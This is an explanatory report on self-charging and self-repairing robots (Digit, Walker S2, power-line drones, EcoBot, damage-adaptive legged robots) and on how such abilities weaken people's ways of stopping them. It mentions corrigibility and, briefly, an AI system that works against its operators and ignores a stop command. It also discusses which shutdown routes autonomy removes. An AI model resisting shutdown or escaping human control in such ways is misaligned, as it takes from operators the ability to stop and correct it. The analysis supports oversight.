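# Robots that power and repair themselves, and what this means for shutting them down

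## How do people stop a robot, and what does it depend on people for?

Nearly all robots need people to keep them running, whether by charging them, replacing worn parts, or fetching them when they get stuck. Engineers have mostly treated this dependence as an expense and tried to reduce it. But it is also an unintended safeguard, because a malfunctioning robot that nobody manages to switch off will eventually run out of power or break down. Robots that recharge and repair themselves weaken that safeguard.

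How much this matters depends on three things that are easy to confuse: whether a robot can keep itself running, whether it has any reason to resist a shutdown, and whether the people it relies on are in a position to stop it. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger without help, but it has no reason to resist being unplugged, and its owner is usually close enough to switch it off. Researchers who study resistance to shutdown call an AI system corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or switch it off and does not work against them. Stopping a robot also poses practical difficulties, even when the robot has no reason to resist.

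### The ways to stop a factory humanoid

Digit is a two-legged robot that Agility Robotics, a company in Salem, Oregon, builds for factories and warehouses. Agility unveiled the latest version, Digit 5, in September 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), it can carry about 50 pounds, load materials onto equipment and sort parts, and its 90-minute battery charges in nine minutes. Earlier versions had to work behind physical barriers, but Agility intends Digit 5 to work near people without barriers. Suppose one of these robots starts carrying parts to the wrong place and knocking into shelves. The people in the building have several ways to stop it.

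The mildest way to stop a robot is to tell it to stop. A supervisor can send the order through the software that manages the fleet, such as Agility's cloud platform, Arc, or say it aloud if the robot takes spoken instructions. The order usually goes to the same computer that runs the robot's task, so it is only as reliable as that computer.

A protective stop needs no supervisor. The *Safety manual for robot* from the industrial robot maker ABB describes how a sensor detects a person and signals the robot's controller through an input reserved for safety, and the controller stops the robot. Digit 5 carries its own sensors and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision when it detects somebody close by, Claims Journal reports.

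People can also use the emergency stop, the red button that machine-safety rules generally require. ABB defines an emergency stop as a state that overrides every other robot control, removes power from the motors, and lasts until somebody resets it by hand. Digit has one button on its body and another on a wireless pendant, a portable control unit, according to a March 2025 announcement by Agility Robotics. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a FORT Robotics pendant for Digit 5 that lets a manager halt a robot instantly. A button on the body has the drawback that somebody must walk up to a malfunctioning machine to press it. The newsletter FutureParty reports a debate over whether an accessible button is the safest option.

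Someone who can reach the robot may be able to disconnect its battery, which works whatever the software is doing. People can also restrain the robot by holding it, tying it to a post or shutting it in a room. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports that the average humanoid of 2025 stood 163 cm tall and weighed 66 kg, so a few adults could probably hold one down, though they might injure their fingers. The barriers around Agility's earlier Digit robots were a permanent form of restraint. Customers of Digit 5 give up this crude safeguard, which never depended on software, and get better sensors in return. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, makes the fair point that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure.

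The remaining ways to stop a robot are slow. Digit has been able to dock at its charging station by itself since 2025, but the building's operator can switch off the station or lock the charging room and wait for the robot's battery to run out. Technicians can also refuse to repair the robot and wait for a joint to wear out.

### What happens when the power goes off

The emergency stop is less simple than the button makes it look. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists for users of its robot arms:

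- Category 0: the power goes off immediately.
- Category 1: the controller brings the machine to an orderly halt with the motors still under power, then removes the power.
- Category 2: the controller brings the machine to a halt and leaves the power on.

In a Category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains that without the brakes, inertia would keep the joints turning. A Category 2 stop is the gentlest, but wenglor's *Stop Category* restricts it to changes of operating mode and rules it out for a shutdown when there is danger, presumably because a machine with live motors can start moving again.

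A category 0 stop works well for an arm on a fixed base, because the arm freezes and the floor holds it up. A walking robot stays upright only because its motors make constant small corrections, so it falls when the stop cuts their power. Locking the joints does not solve the problem. Prather and Keller warn that engineers must generally assume that a locked pose is unstable. A machine of more than 60 kg can trap whatever it falls on, which outside a factory might be a pet or a toddler.

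According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third-generation Digit's only dedicated safety function was a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell over when it lost communication with the controller. Later Digits have an onboard safety computer, separate from the main control system, that can step in if the main system has a bug or makes a bad decision. They also have a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before the power goes off or when the robot loses communication.

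Even a controlled halt may fail if it comes at the wrong moment, such as when the robot has one foot in the air and is holding a heavy load out in front. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask, "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?" and define the problem mathematically. If the robot is in state x when the stop begins, V(x) is the probability that a fallback program brings it to a stable standing pose within a set time, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint going past its limit. A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least α, a threshold engineers choose. A higher α gives a wider safety margin but interrupts the robot's work more often.

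Computing V(x) exactly is impractical for a machine with so many joints, and measuring it on hardware would break robots. So Sun and colleagues took states from the logs of a real robot, triggered the stop from each one in simulation, and recorded whether the robot reached the standing pose safely. They trained a neural network on the results, with extra samples from the region where its predictions were worst. The network then ran as a monitor on a Unitree G1 humanoid. Such a monitor can trigger the stop by itself before the robot reaches a state where it can no longer stop safely.

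*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) addresses states from which a humanoid robot can no longer stop safely. Its method makes two separate estimates of whether stopping is feasible, and the robot commits to the stop only when both are favourable. Otherwise, it stops balancing and goes into a damped fall. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has circulated a committee draft of safety requirements for industrial robots that balance themselves.

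This work makes humanoids safer to stand next to, but it also changes what the stop button does. On a fixed arm with a category 0 stop, the button cuts the power, so it works even if the robot's task software is entirely wrong. On a walking robot, the button starts another program, which needs a charged battery, working sensors and working motors. A separate safety computer reduces this dependence on the robot's own condition but does not end it. People can still cut the power to a humanoid that does not respond and let it fall, and sometimes they should, but designers cannot make that the routine way to stop a robot in a room full of workers.

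### Stops that need nobody to act

Most of the methods above are stops by command, which happen because a person or a safety device acts. Pulling out a battery is hardly a command in the everyday sense, but it counts as one here, like the button and the radio order, because somebody has to do it. A stop by depletion happens when the battery runs flat because nobody recharged it, or when a part wears out and nobody replaces it.

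Battery depletion is a poor safety measure in most respects. It is slow, may leave a robot lying across a doorway, and stops working machines as well as faulty ones. But an empty battery still stops a robot when nobody sends a stop command or the robot doesn't carry it out. People may not send one because they haven't noticed a fault, for instance in a warehouse that runs unattended at night. The robot may fail to carry it out because of a bug, a broken radio link, an intruder who has taken over the controls, or an AI system that works against its operators.

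Manufacturers already build robots that stop when the battery is low. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* lists low battery, along with a detected fall and a stop command from the app, among the events that may make the company's four-legged robot, the RBQ, halt or cut motor power. A low-battery stop normally relies on a program or circuit that reads the charge level and acts before the battery is empty. If that program or circuit fails, the motors will still stop when the battery runs out.

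Locking the charging station combines human action with battery depletion. Someone has to lock it, but the robot then receives no signal and has no command to carry out. It stops when its battery runs out, so this is best counted as depletion that a person has arranged. The need for a person to arrange it matters because a robot that docks by itself keeps running when workers are distracted or absent, whereas one that a worker has to plug in stops unless someone decides every few hours to keep it going.

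*Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Agility is aiming for Digit 5 to work more than 20 hours a day. Ninety minutes of work for every nine minutes of charging would allow almost 22. But this design also means the robot has to recharge more often. The 2025 Digit ran for up to four hours on a charge, so if the charging dock is switched off, a Digit 5 should stop well before the older model would have.

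### Energy, repair and the ladder of dependence

Roboticists have terms for these abilities, but the terms do not quite fit the problem of stopping a machine. *Dynamic Power Distribution and Energy Management in a Reconfigurable Multi-Robotic Organism* (Raja and Scholz, 2014) defines energy autonomy, or self-sufficiency, as a mobile robot's ability to regain energy from its environment by itself and so prolong its operation. The environment here includes power stations. Among the outside factors that limit a robot's energy autonomy, the paper lists the number of stations within reach, the number of other robots competing for them, and the obstacles in the way. By this definition, a robot that walks to a wall charger and a rover with solar panels are both energy-autonomous.

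Those two cases are very different for anyone who wants to stop the machine, because the wall charger has an owner who can cut off the power. Energy autonomy here means a robot's ability to get the energy it needs without a person supplying it, whether the source is managed or ambient. A managed supply is one that some person or organisation can withhold, such as a charging dock or a battery station. Sunlight, plant matter and scrap are ambient supplies, which nobody in particular can withhold.

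To cut a robot off from a power supply they control, people also have to close every route to that supply, including routes through other robots. Raja and Scholz describe SuperBot, a set of robot modules from the University of Southern California that join together and share power through their connectors. If every module in a group is dead, connecting any one of them to an outside source lets the whole group recharge in turn. Locking a robot's dock therefore does little if a neighbour that can share power with it still has access to another dock.

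Self-maintenance is a robot's ability to keep itself working by recharging, replacing parts, and repairing damage or working around it. The roboticists Yuta and Hada proposed a precursor to this idea, a benchmark for long-term autonomy. Raja and Scholz summarise the physical side of autonomy as including "self-healing or self-renovation, without any external intervention", as well as the ability to move about in a self-contained body. Fault tolerance, such as surviving a short circuit without losing all the electronics, is a modest form of self-maintenance.

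Put together, energy and repair give a rough ladder, on which each rung removes some need for people:

1. A person charges the robot.
2. The robot docks at a managed supply, or changes its own battery there, as some humanoids now do.
3. The robot draws on an ambient supply.
4. The robot replaces its own worn parts from a stock that people provide.
5. The robot, or a group of robots, makes the parts.

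Digit stands on the second rung. The order is only approximate, since a machine can rank high on power and low on repair, or the reverse. NASA's Spirit rover ran on sunlight on Mars, where nobody could replace even a wheel. A laboratory robot might swap its own modules but get its power from a wall socket. The weaker of the two abilities usually decides how long a machine lasts, so a solar-powered robot that can't be repaired will still stop by depletion, but later, and because it runs out of working parts rather than energy.

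The ladder also shows what people could withhold from a robot at each rung. On the first two rungs, whoever controls the plug or the key to the dock can withhold energy. On the third, nobody can, so people must rely on commands, force, or waiting for something to break. On the fourth, the people who fill the stockroom can withhold supplies, but this has no effect until the shelves are empty. Even on the fifth, robots need raw materials and manufactured parts, especially computer chips, which come from factories run by many people. A machine that needed nobody would have to replace those factories too.

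### What control means for a robot

Discussions of AI often leave "control" undefined, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome is not certain in advance, and to achieve them reliably. This includes the ability to change those goals later, and it requires a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do about it, and intervening.

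For a robot, this means that the people in control can stop it, redirect it, and recover it in a known condition and place. A category 1 stop followed by a manual reset allows all three. On ABB's arms, somebody releases the emergency button, presses another to turn the motors on, and can then give the robot its next job. But people can have one of these abilities without the others. Running out of energy only stops a robot, wherever it happens to be, and someone has to go and get it.

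To stop a robot by command, people, or a device acting for them, must sense the fault, decide what to do and intervene. If any of these steps fails, the robot keeps running. Depletion is a useful backstop because a robot that depends on a person to charge it will stop when its battery runs out, even if all three steps fail.

Chin and colleagues add that control always depends on who is exercising it and on the level of goal involved. In a warehouse full of Digits, the worker with the pendant can stop a robot that is about to hit a shelf. The manager with access to Arc can give the fleet other work or shut off the chargers. Agility can decide whether there will be spare legs next year. Any one of them may lose their control while the others keep theirs, and the manufacturer's ability to stop sending parts is little help to a worker whose pendant has failed.

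## How far can robots supply their own power?

Switching off the chargers can stop a fleet of Digits only if the robots have no other source of energy. How easily they could find one depends on how much power they need. *Stay Seated* (2026), a study of a humanoid that pushes itself around on an office chair with casters, reports measured power use rather than a manufacturer's figure. The robot drew 111 watts from its battery while standing and 101 watts while sitting. At those rates, its 421-watt-hour battery would last 3.8 hours standing and 4.2 seated. These are rough figures because the measurement covers only one minute in each posture.

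Walking takes more power than standing still. Spot, a four-legged robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics, has a 564-watt-hour battery and typically runs for about 90 minutes, according to the company's *Spot Specifications*. That is an average of about 375 watts. A legged robot therefore needs roughly 100 watts to stand still and several hundred to do useful work.

### Docking

Robots have charged themselves since the late 1940s, when William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built small wheeled "tortoises" that steered by light. When its battery was low, a tortoise headed for the bright lamp in its hutch, where it recharged. In the 1960s, engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the Beast, which wandered the corridors, felt along the walls for an electrical outlet and plugged itself in. Preventing the Beast from recharging meant cutting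 off every outlet it could reach, rather than unplugging a single hutch.

In *The Robotarium*, Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues (2016) measured how reliably docking works. The Robotarium is a table-sized arena at the Georgia Institute of Technology where outside researchers can run their programs on a swarm of 60-gram wheeled robots. Each robot runs for up to 40 minutes and takes about 45 minutes to recharge. An overhead camera tracks the robots, and coils under the floor charge them wirelessly.

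In three trials lasting 140, 148 and 240 minutes, three robots recharged automatically 111, 117 and 180 times. People had to step in twice in the first trial and once in the second, each time because a robot's onboard control software had frozen, not because of the chargers. Pickem and colleagues therefore put the success rates at 98.1%, 99.1% and 100%.

Pickem and colleagues fit so many charges into a few hours by cutting each cycle to about three minutes of running and three of charging, which makes it hard to tell how long a robot would last in normal use. If the freezes were related to docking, three in 408 charges would mean about one every eight days for a robot on full-length cycles. If they depended on running time, three in 26 robot-hours would mean about one every nine hours. Running time seems the more likely explanation, because the software froze.

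Heat can also slow charging for larger robots. Spot's dock takes about 50 minutes to charge the battery to 80% in a room at 25°C, but two and a half hours at 35°C. If Spot always left the dock at 80%, it could work nearly 60% of the time at 25°C, but only about a third of the time at 35°C.

Robots in a fleet may also have to wait for a charger. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulated two, four or six robots sharing one or two charging stations. Each robot went to charge when its battery fell to 25% and stayed until it was full. The average wait ranged from about 20 minutes, for two robots with 2-kilowatt-hour batteries, to 487 minutes, for six robots with batteries twice that size. The number and power of the chargers mattered more than battery size. Bigger batteries did not solve the problem because each robot then occupied the charger for longer.

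A hospital manager would want more chargers, but a shortage makes the robot fleet easier to stop. If six robots share one charging station, switching it off prevents all six from recharging there.

### Changing batteries

A robot that swaps its battery can skip most of the time at the charger. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTECH released a video of its humanoid Walker S2 doing this without help, which it called a world first. Walker S2 has two 48-volt lithium packs. The swap goes roughly like this:

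1. The robot's software monitors the charge and chooses between swapping and recharging according to the priority of the task, as UBTECH describes it.
2. The robot walks to the battery station and stands facing away from it, as Live Science's *China launches world's first robot that can run by itself 24/7* recounts from the video.
3. It reaches behind itself, pulls the empty pack out of its back and places it in the station to charge.
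4. Meanwhile the other pack carries the whole load. Dai, in *World's first 24/7 humanoid robot with autonomous battery swapping unveiled in Shenzhen*, explains that the electronics also prevent the current surges and sparks that can occur when a battery connects to a live circuit.
5. The robot takes a charged pack from the station, fits it and goes back to work.

UBTECH says the swap takes no more than three minutes. According to heise's *Working 24/7*, one pack lasts two hours of walking or about four hours of standing work, and recharges in up to 90 minutes. Live Science seems to give the same run times for both packs together. On heise's figures, swapping takes up only about 2% of a walking robot's time, and one spare pack per robot is enough because the spare recharges before the robot needs it.

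This makes the robot harder to stop in two ways. First, switching off the station does not immediately cut off the supply, because any charged packs in the rack still work, so somebody has to lock those up too. Second, China Daily's *Humanoid robot Walker S2 launches autonomous battery swapping* (2025) reports that the second pack takes over if the main one fails. This helps when the robot is carrying something heavy, but a worker who pulls out one battery in an emergency has not cut the power.

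People still have to supply the battery packs. CyberGuy's *Humanoid robot swaps its own battery to work 24/7* reports that the stations monitor battery health and that a technician can replace a pack that is wearing out.

Other manufacturers have followed. Atlas, a 90-kilogram humanoid, runs for four hours, or two with heavy lifting, and swaps its own battery in three minutes, according to Boston Dynamics' (2025) specification sheet. Its charger fills a battery in an hour and a half from a 110-volt supply, the household voltage in the United States. In January, Boston Dynamics (2026) announced that the year's first robots would go to Hyundai, its majority shareholder, and Google DeepMind.

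Gonzales (2026), in *Galbot's S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours*, reports that the S1, a robot from the Beijing company Galbot, can run for up to eight hours and changes its own battery. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung's humanoid robot could self-swap its dual batteries*, describes a report of a Samsung robot that can swap its two battery packs in ten minutes, and expects Samsung to show it at the CES trade fair in 2027.

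UBTECH unveiled Walker S2's successor, Walker S3, on November 29, 2026. TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026) reports that the robot can work for up to eight hours on a charge and that its batteries can be removed while it is running. UBTECH says a swap takes 30 seconds, but the launch coverage doesn't make clear whether the robot or a worker does it. If a worker does, Walker S3 depends more on people than Walker S2 does.

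Eight hours would be a large improvement. Only that July, UBTECH defended the battery life of another of its robots, the U1, by pointing out that full-size humanoids typically run for two to four hours, according to TechNode's *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four hours* (2026). A rough calculation suggests that eight hours is possible, but more plausible for sorting small parts than for carrying boxes all day. Eight hours at the standing power in *Stay Seated* would take about 0.9 kilowatt-hours, or four to five kilograms of lithium battery. Eight hours at Spot's average power would take 3 kilowatt-hours, or about 15 kilograms of battery, which is a quarter of Walker S3's 59.3-kilogram weight.

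All these numbers come from the manufacturers or from press reports about them. UBTECH has published no independent tests of Walker S3 and has named no customer or delivery date (Faisal, 2026, *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries*).

The evidence of factory use is thin. The battery maker CATL says the S1 already moves and picks materials on its production lines, though CATL is Galbot's partner. UBTECH says it sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, Faisal reports. But MERICS, a research institute that studies China, describes UBTECH's partnerships with large technology companies as pilots and concept tests so far. Airbus, which agreed to buy some Walker S2s for aircraft assembly, calls its project an "early concept testing phase".

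Sales and shift figures also don't show how often a person had to help. The Chinese robot maker AGIBOT has proposed a measure that multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous working hours and by their output relative to a human worker's. O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, welcomes the idea because a robot's total switched-on time often includes operator interventions, resets and pauses to cool down. For battery swapping, the useful figure would be how many swaps a robot completes on a working production line before a person has to step in.

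The best measured results for swapping come from a much smaller machine. *Battery-Swapping Multi-Agent System for Sustained Operation of Large Planetary Fleets* (Holand, Homer and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype for the Moon or Mars in which a 15-kilogram hub changes the batteries of 2.5-kilogram rovers. A rover drives into the hub's port, and two arms lift it level with a rack of batteries. The hub then pushes the empty battery into a free slot, lines up a full one and pushes it into the rover.

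The swapping mechanism worked 50 times out of 50. In a fuller indoor test, the rovers navigated to the hub, docked, swapped and left 15 times in a row without human help, taking 98 seconds on average. These are good results from small samples. Those 15 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 20%. A robot that works around the clock and swaps every two hours needs 12 swaps a day, so even a 1% failure rate would leave it stuck about once every eight days.

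Outdoors, docking worked when the machines faced up or down a 10-degree slope but failed at 13 degrees. When the machines stood sideways on the slope, the battery swap failed even at 10 degrees, because the battery slid out of line in the gap between hub and rover. A humanoid on a flat factory floor avoids this problem, but it has to use its own arms to align the battery.

Holand and colleagues also calculate how many rovers one hub can support. A hub that generates power P and uses H itself has P − H left for rovers. Each rover needs the larger of B, the power required to charge one battery in the available time, and M, the rover's average power consumption. The hub can therefore support (P − H) / max(B, M) rovers, rounded down. If the hub stops, all of its rovers stop too, unless another hub is in range.

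### Drones on pads and power lines

Small drones have a harder energy problem than walking robots because they use a lot of power just to stay in the air. They usually recharge at a dock. Malyuta, Brommer and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Duration Fully Autonomous Operation of Rotorcraft UAS for Remote-Sensing Data Acquisition*, built a drone that returns to its base by GPS and then uses a camera to find printed markers beside a charging pad. It lands on the 90-centimetre-square pad and charges through contacts in its legs.

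Outdoors, the drone operated for four hours and made 22 flights without human help. It spent only about 10% of the time collecting data and much of the rest charging. Dirt and dust on the pad sometimes blocked the electrical contact, and one piece of software often crashed after running for a long time. The pad plugs into an ordinary outlet, so the owner can cut off the drone's power supply as easily as a robot vacuum cleaner's.

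Drones that charge from overhead power lines are more independent. *Autonomous Overhead Powerline Recharging for Uninterrupted Drone Operations* (Hoang, Nyboe and colleagues, 2024) describes a 4.3-kilogram drone, built at the University of Southern Denmark, with a gripper on top. The gripper is a magnetic core, split into two halves and wound with wire. As the drone flies up underneath a power cable, a sloping guide steers the cable into the core, and the upward push closes the two halves around it. The alternating current in the cable produces a changing magnetic field, which induces a current in the winding and charges the battery. Magnetic force also keeps the gripper shut, so the drone can switch off its motors and hang from the line.

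The drone charges faster when the line carries more current. It got 15 watts from a line carrying 100 amperes and about 50 watts at 300 amperes, and Hoang and colleagues calculate that it would get 181 watts at 1,000 amperes. Flying uses far more power, nearly 700 watts judging by the size of the battery and how quickly it drains. The drone can fly for 7.5 minutes before its battery falls to 45%, when it no longer has enough thrust to take off reliably. At 50 watts, it has to hang on the line for almost 14 minutes for each minute of flight.

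The longest test took place at an airport in Odense and lasted more than two hours, with five cycles of flying and charging. The drone broke off one landing because it was outside its safety margins, then tried again and succeeded. Hoang and colleagues describe the endurance as "essentially unlimited", which somewhat overstates what the test showed. A person started and stopped each charge from a laptop, each cycle used only about a fifth of the battery, and the "inspection" consisted of hovering under the cable. Starting the charge at a set battery voltage should be easy to automate. Ice, wind and months of wear seem like bigger obstacles, and the paper leaves bad weather to future work.

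A power line is a managed supply because it has an owner, but the owner cannot easily withhold power from one drone. Cutting the current would black out everyone else on the line, and the drone could fly to another line. To stop the drone, somebody would probably have to catch it, jam it or shoot it down.

Charging stations mounted on the lines restore some of this control. *AERIAL-CORE* (2024) describes a lightweight station that harvests energy from the line's magnetic field, stores it in a battery and uses it to charge drones. The station's owner could switch it off, or make it check a drone's identity, without affecting the line.

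At least two companies want to sell self-charging drones to electricity utilities. *Self-charging drones offer utilities continuous line maintenance* (EE Power) describes Nomadic Drones, whose machines land on high-voltage lines and charge there. *Fighting fire before it sparks* (Kromer, 2025) traces the other company, Voltair, to a project by two engineering students at the University of Washington. In December 2025 the start-up investor Y Combinator (2025) said Voltair made drones that perch on power lines "like birds". A Y Combinator launch notice instead describes charging pads on utility poles, each giving drones access to 1,000 square miles, a circle with a radius of about 18 miles. If Voltair has settled on pads, presumably for practical reasons rather than for safety, its drones are less independent, because people can switch off a pad without cutting power to the town.

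### Sunlight

Solar panels produce little power per square metre, so machines that run on sunlight for months are light, slow or both. Airbus's Zephyr, a solar-powered aircraft that has a 25-metre wingspan and weighs about as much as an adult, stayed in the air for 64 days in 2022. Saildrone's uncrewed boats are driven by the wind and use solar panels to power their electronics. One sailed around Antarctica in 196 days in 2019.

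The Mars rovers show how little power a useful machine can run on. Holand and colleagues give the output of the solar panels on Spirit and Opportunity as 0.9 kilowatts at their peak and 0.41 kilowatts later in the mission, but these figures are almost certainly kilowatt-hours per Martian day, which would average about 37 watts and then 17. Even the higher average is a third of what the humanoid in *Stay Seated* used to stand still. To run on so little, the rovers drove slowly and spent much of their time parked. Solar panels also produce less when dusty and nothing at night.

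NASA's later rovers, Curiosity and Perseverance, each carry a generator that turns some of the heat from a radioactive source into about 110 watts of electricity, day and night. Each rover brings all its fuel with it, so the supply is neither managed nor ambient, but its effect on control resembles that of sunlight because nobody can take the fuel away after launch. The rovers are the size of a car, yet each runs on roughly the power that the much smaller humanoid needed to stand.

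A solar-powered machine can also keep running after people lose the ability to command it, as the communications satellite Galaxy 15 did for months in 2010.

Sunlight could still power a humanoid. A square metre of good solar panel in a sunny place produces about 1 kilowatt-hour a day, enough for the *Stay Seated* robot to stand for nine hours, or for Spot to walk for a little under three. A humanoid could not easily wear a panel that size, but it might unfold one with its hands. A panel small enough to carry around could not power continuous heavy work, but a robot that works for a few hours and then waits for its battery to recharge could manage on much less energy than a factory robot uses.

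### Biomass

A robot can also get energy from food. EcoBot-II, built by researchers in Bristol, ran on dead flies and other unrefined insect matter. *Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) describes its microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down food and release electrons that flow through a circuit. The robot ran for 12 days, moving towards light, measuring the temperature and sending the reading by radio about every 14 minutes.

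The gaps are long because fuel cells of this kind produce so little power. Their current is steady but too weak to run a motor or radio directly, so the robot has to store energy and use it in bursts. Cells delivering 1 milliwatt, for example, would produce 0.84 joules in 14 minutes, enough to run a 1-watt load for less than a second. More cells would supply more power but also add weight for the robot to move.

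The energy in food also limits a robot's power, however good fuel cells become. A housefly contains perhaps 80 joules of chemical energy. A robot that ate one every hour and turned all of that energy into electricity would have about 22 milliwatts. A robot that uses 111 watts standing still would need about 5,000 flies an hour.

EcoBot-II also depended on people to load its fuel. Its successor, EcoBot-III, which the Bristol group presented in 2010, had an artificial gut that took in food, passed it through the fuel cells and got rid of the waste. It ran for about a week. This brought robots closer to feeding themselves but did little to close the gap in power.

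Burning biomass would supply more energy. A kilogram of dry wood releases about 5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so even a small engine that is 10% efficient could get 0.5 kilowatt-hours out of it, slightly more than the capacity of the battery in *Stay Seated*. In the 2000s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded early work on a robot called EATR that would have gathered plant matter and burned it for power. Such a robot would be clumsy, since it would need to find dry fuel, cut it, feed a furnace and clear out the ash, all without setting fire to its surroundings.

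### Does high power always mean a managed supply?

So far, the humanoids and four-legged robots that can lift loads or keep up with a walking person mostly get their energy from docks and battery stations. Robots that run on sunlight or biomass are very light, very slow or idle for most of the day. The main reason is that ambient sources deliver energy slowly. A battery can store that energy for later use, but it doesn't raise the average power available.

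The pattern is weaker protection than it seems, because a robot that needs a managed supply may not need its owner's supply. The Beast could use any outlet in the corridor, and a drone can draw power from a line without the utility's permission. Atlas's charger runs on ordinary American mains voltage, so the robot depends on its owner for the special battery and charger rather than the electricity. A robot with hands good enough to change its own battery might also be able to carry a charger to another socket. That hardly matters in a locked factory, but in a city full of outlets, no single person could cut off the supply.

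| Method and example | Power delivered | Run time | Who can withhold the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless floor charger: Robotarium | About 2 W per robot, estimated from battery size | Up to 40 minutes per 45-minute charge | The laboratory |
| Dock: Spot | About 280 W, averaged over a full charge at 25°C | About 90 minutes per charge | Whoever controls the dock or its outlet |
| Battery swap: Atlas | One charged battery in 3 minutes | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting | Whoever controls the station and the charged packs |
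| Charging pad: Malyuta and colleagues' drone | Enough to collect data about 10% of the time | 22 flights in 4 hours | Whoever controls the pad or its outlet |
| Power line: Hoang and colleagues' drone | 50 W at about 300 amperes | 7.5 minutes of flight per 100 minutes or so of charging | The line's operator, by cutting off its customers too |
| Sunlight: Spirit and Opportunity | About 37 W on average, later 17 W | Years, with long idle periods | Nobody |
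| Radioactive source: Curiosity and Perseverance | About 110 W | Years | Nobody after launch |
| Biomass: EcoBot-II | A small fraction of a watt | 12 days, with a transmission about every 14 minutes | The people who load the fuel, or nobody if the robot can forage |

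## How far can robots repair themselves and one another?

A robot with an unlimited supply of energy still wears out. Screws loosen, cables fray and gears lose teeth. How long it lasts without human help depends on its repair coverage, the share of its failures that robots can fix on their own.

People use "self-repair" for several abilities that have little in common. A robot may work around damage by moving differently, heal a damaged material, replace a broken part, or rebuild its body from spare modules. Robots are already good at working around damage, but doing so doesn't fix the broken part.

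### Working around damage

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body. The robot made a movement, recorded how it tilted, and generated a set of simulated bodies that would have tilted the same way. It then made the movement for which their predicted tilts differed most, and used the result to improve the simulations. After about 16 rounds, it had a good enough model to plan a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the model no longer matched the sensor readings, so the robot revised it and planned a limping gait.

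This was slow, because the robot had to work out what was wrong before it could compensate. In 2015 Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret skipped the diagnosis. While their six-legged robot was still intact, a computer simulated a huge number of gaits and kept about 13,000 that used the legs in different ways, each with a predicted speed. After an injury, the robot searched this library:

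1. It tried the most promising gait and measured its real speed with an onboard camera.
2. It corrected the predicted speed of that gait and of similar ones. If one gait failed because it relied on a broken leg, others that relied on the same leg dropped down the list too.
3. It stopped when the best speed it had measured was at least 90% of the best speed it still predicted for any gait.

The search usually took less than two minutes. An earlier six-legged robot needed 20 minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Hexapod Figures Out How to Walk After You Chop Its Leg Off*. That robot walked at 26 centimetres per second when intact, 8 after losing a leg, and 18 once it had adapted.

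Some newer robots adapt within seconds. Skild AI, a company that makes control software for robots, locked one leg of a four-legged robot, a fault that had never come up in its software's training. The robot tipped forwards, shifted its weight back onto the other three legs and was walking after two or three seconds. *LocoFormer* (Liu, 2025) describes a single controller that copes with motor failures on various robots. In extreme cases, it learns from early falls and does better in later attempts.

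Skild AI also jammed the wheels of a robot with wheeled legs. The software detected that its commands to the wheels no longer moved the robot, and switched to walking. This is useful in a warehouse with debris on the floor, but it means people can't count on stopping such a robot by jamming its wheels.

Heavier robots have more difficulty compensating for faults. Small four-legged robots often respond with rapid corrective steps, but large ones have too much mass and too little spare motor power for this, as Gravina, Rossini and colleagues point out in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026). They trained a controller that also adjusts the rhythm of the robot's steps when a motor loses power. It worked on flat ground on a real 68-kilogram robot, about the weight of a humanoid, but was tested on uneven terrain only in simulation.

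Having only two legs is a further problem for a humanoid. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) weakened or stiffened the hips, knees and ankles of a simulated humanoid. Small corrections at each joint helped when the fault was mild or moderate, but not when a severe fault upset the balance of the whole body. Robots with more legs can recover from much worse damage. In *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025), a real robot fell over as soon as it lost a front leg, or two of its legs. It walked again after the software found a new gait, though it veered off course more than the simulation predicted.

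Outside a laboratory, a robot also has to notice the damage and recover from whatever position it is in. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes software that predicts the result of each action and starts retraining itself when the predictions go wrong. When the experimenters halved the gear ratio of one joint in a simulated two-legged walker, most measures of performance were heading back to normal within two minutes of simulated time. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, tests recovery without putting the robot back on its feet between trials, so each new gait starts from the position and speed at which the last one ended.

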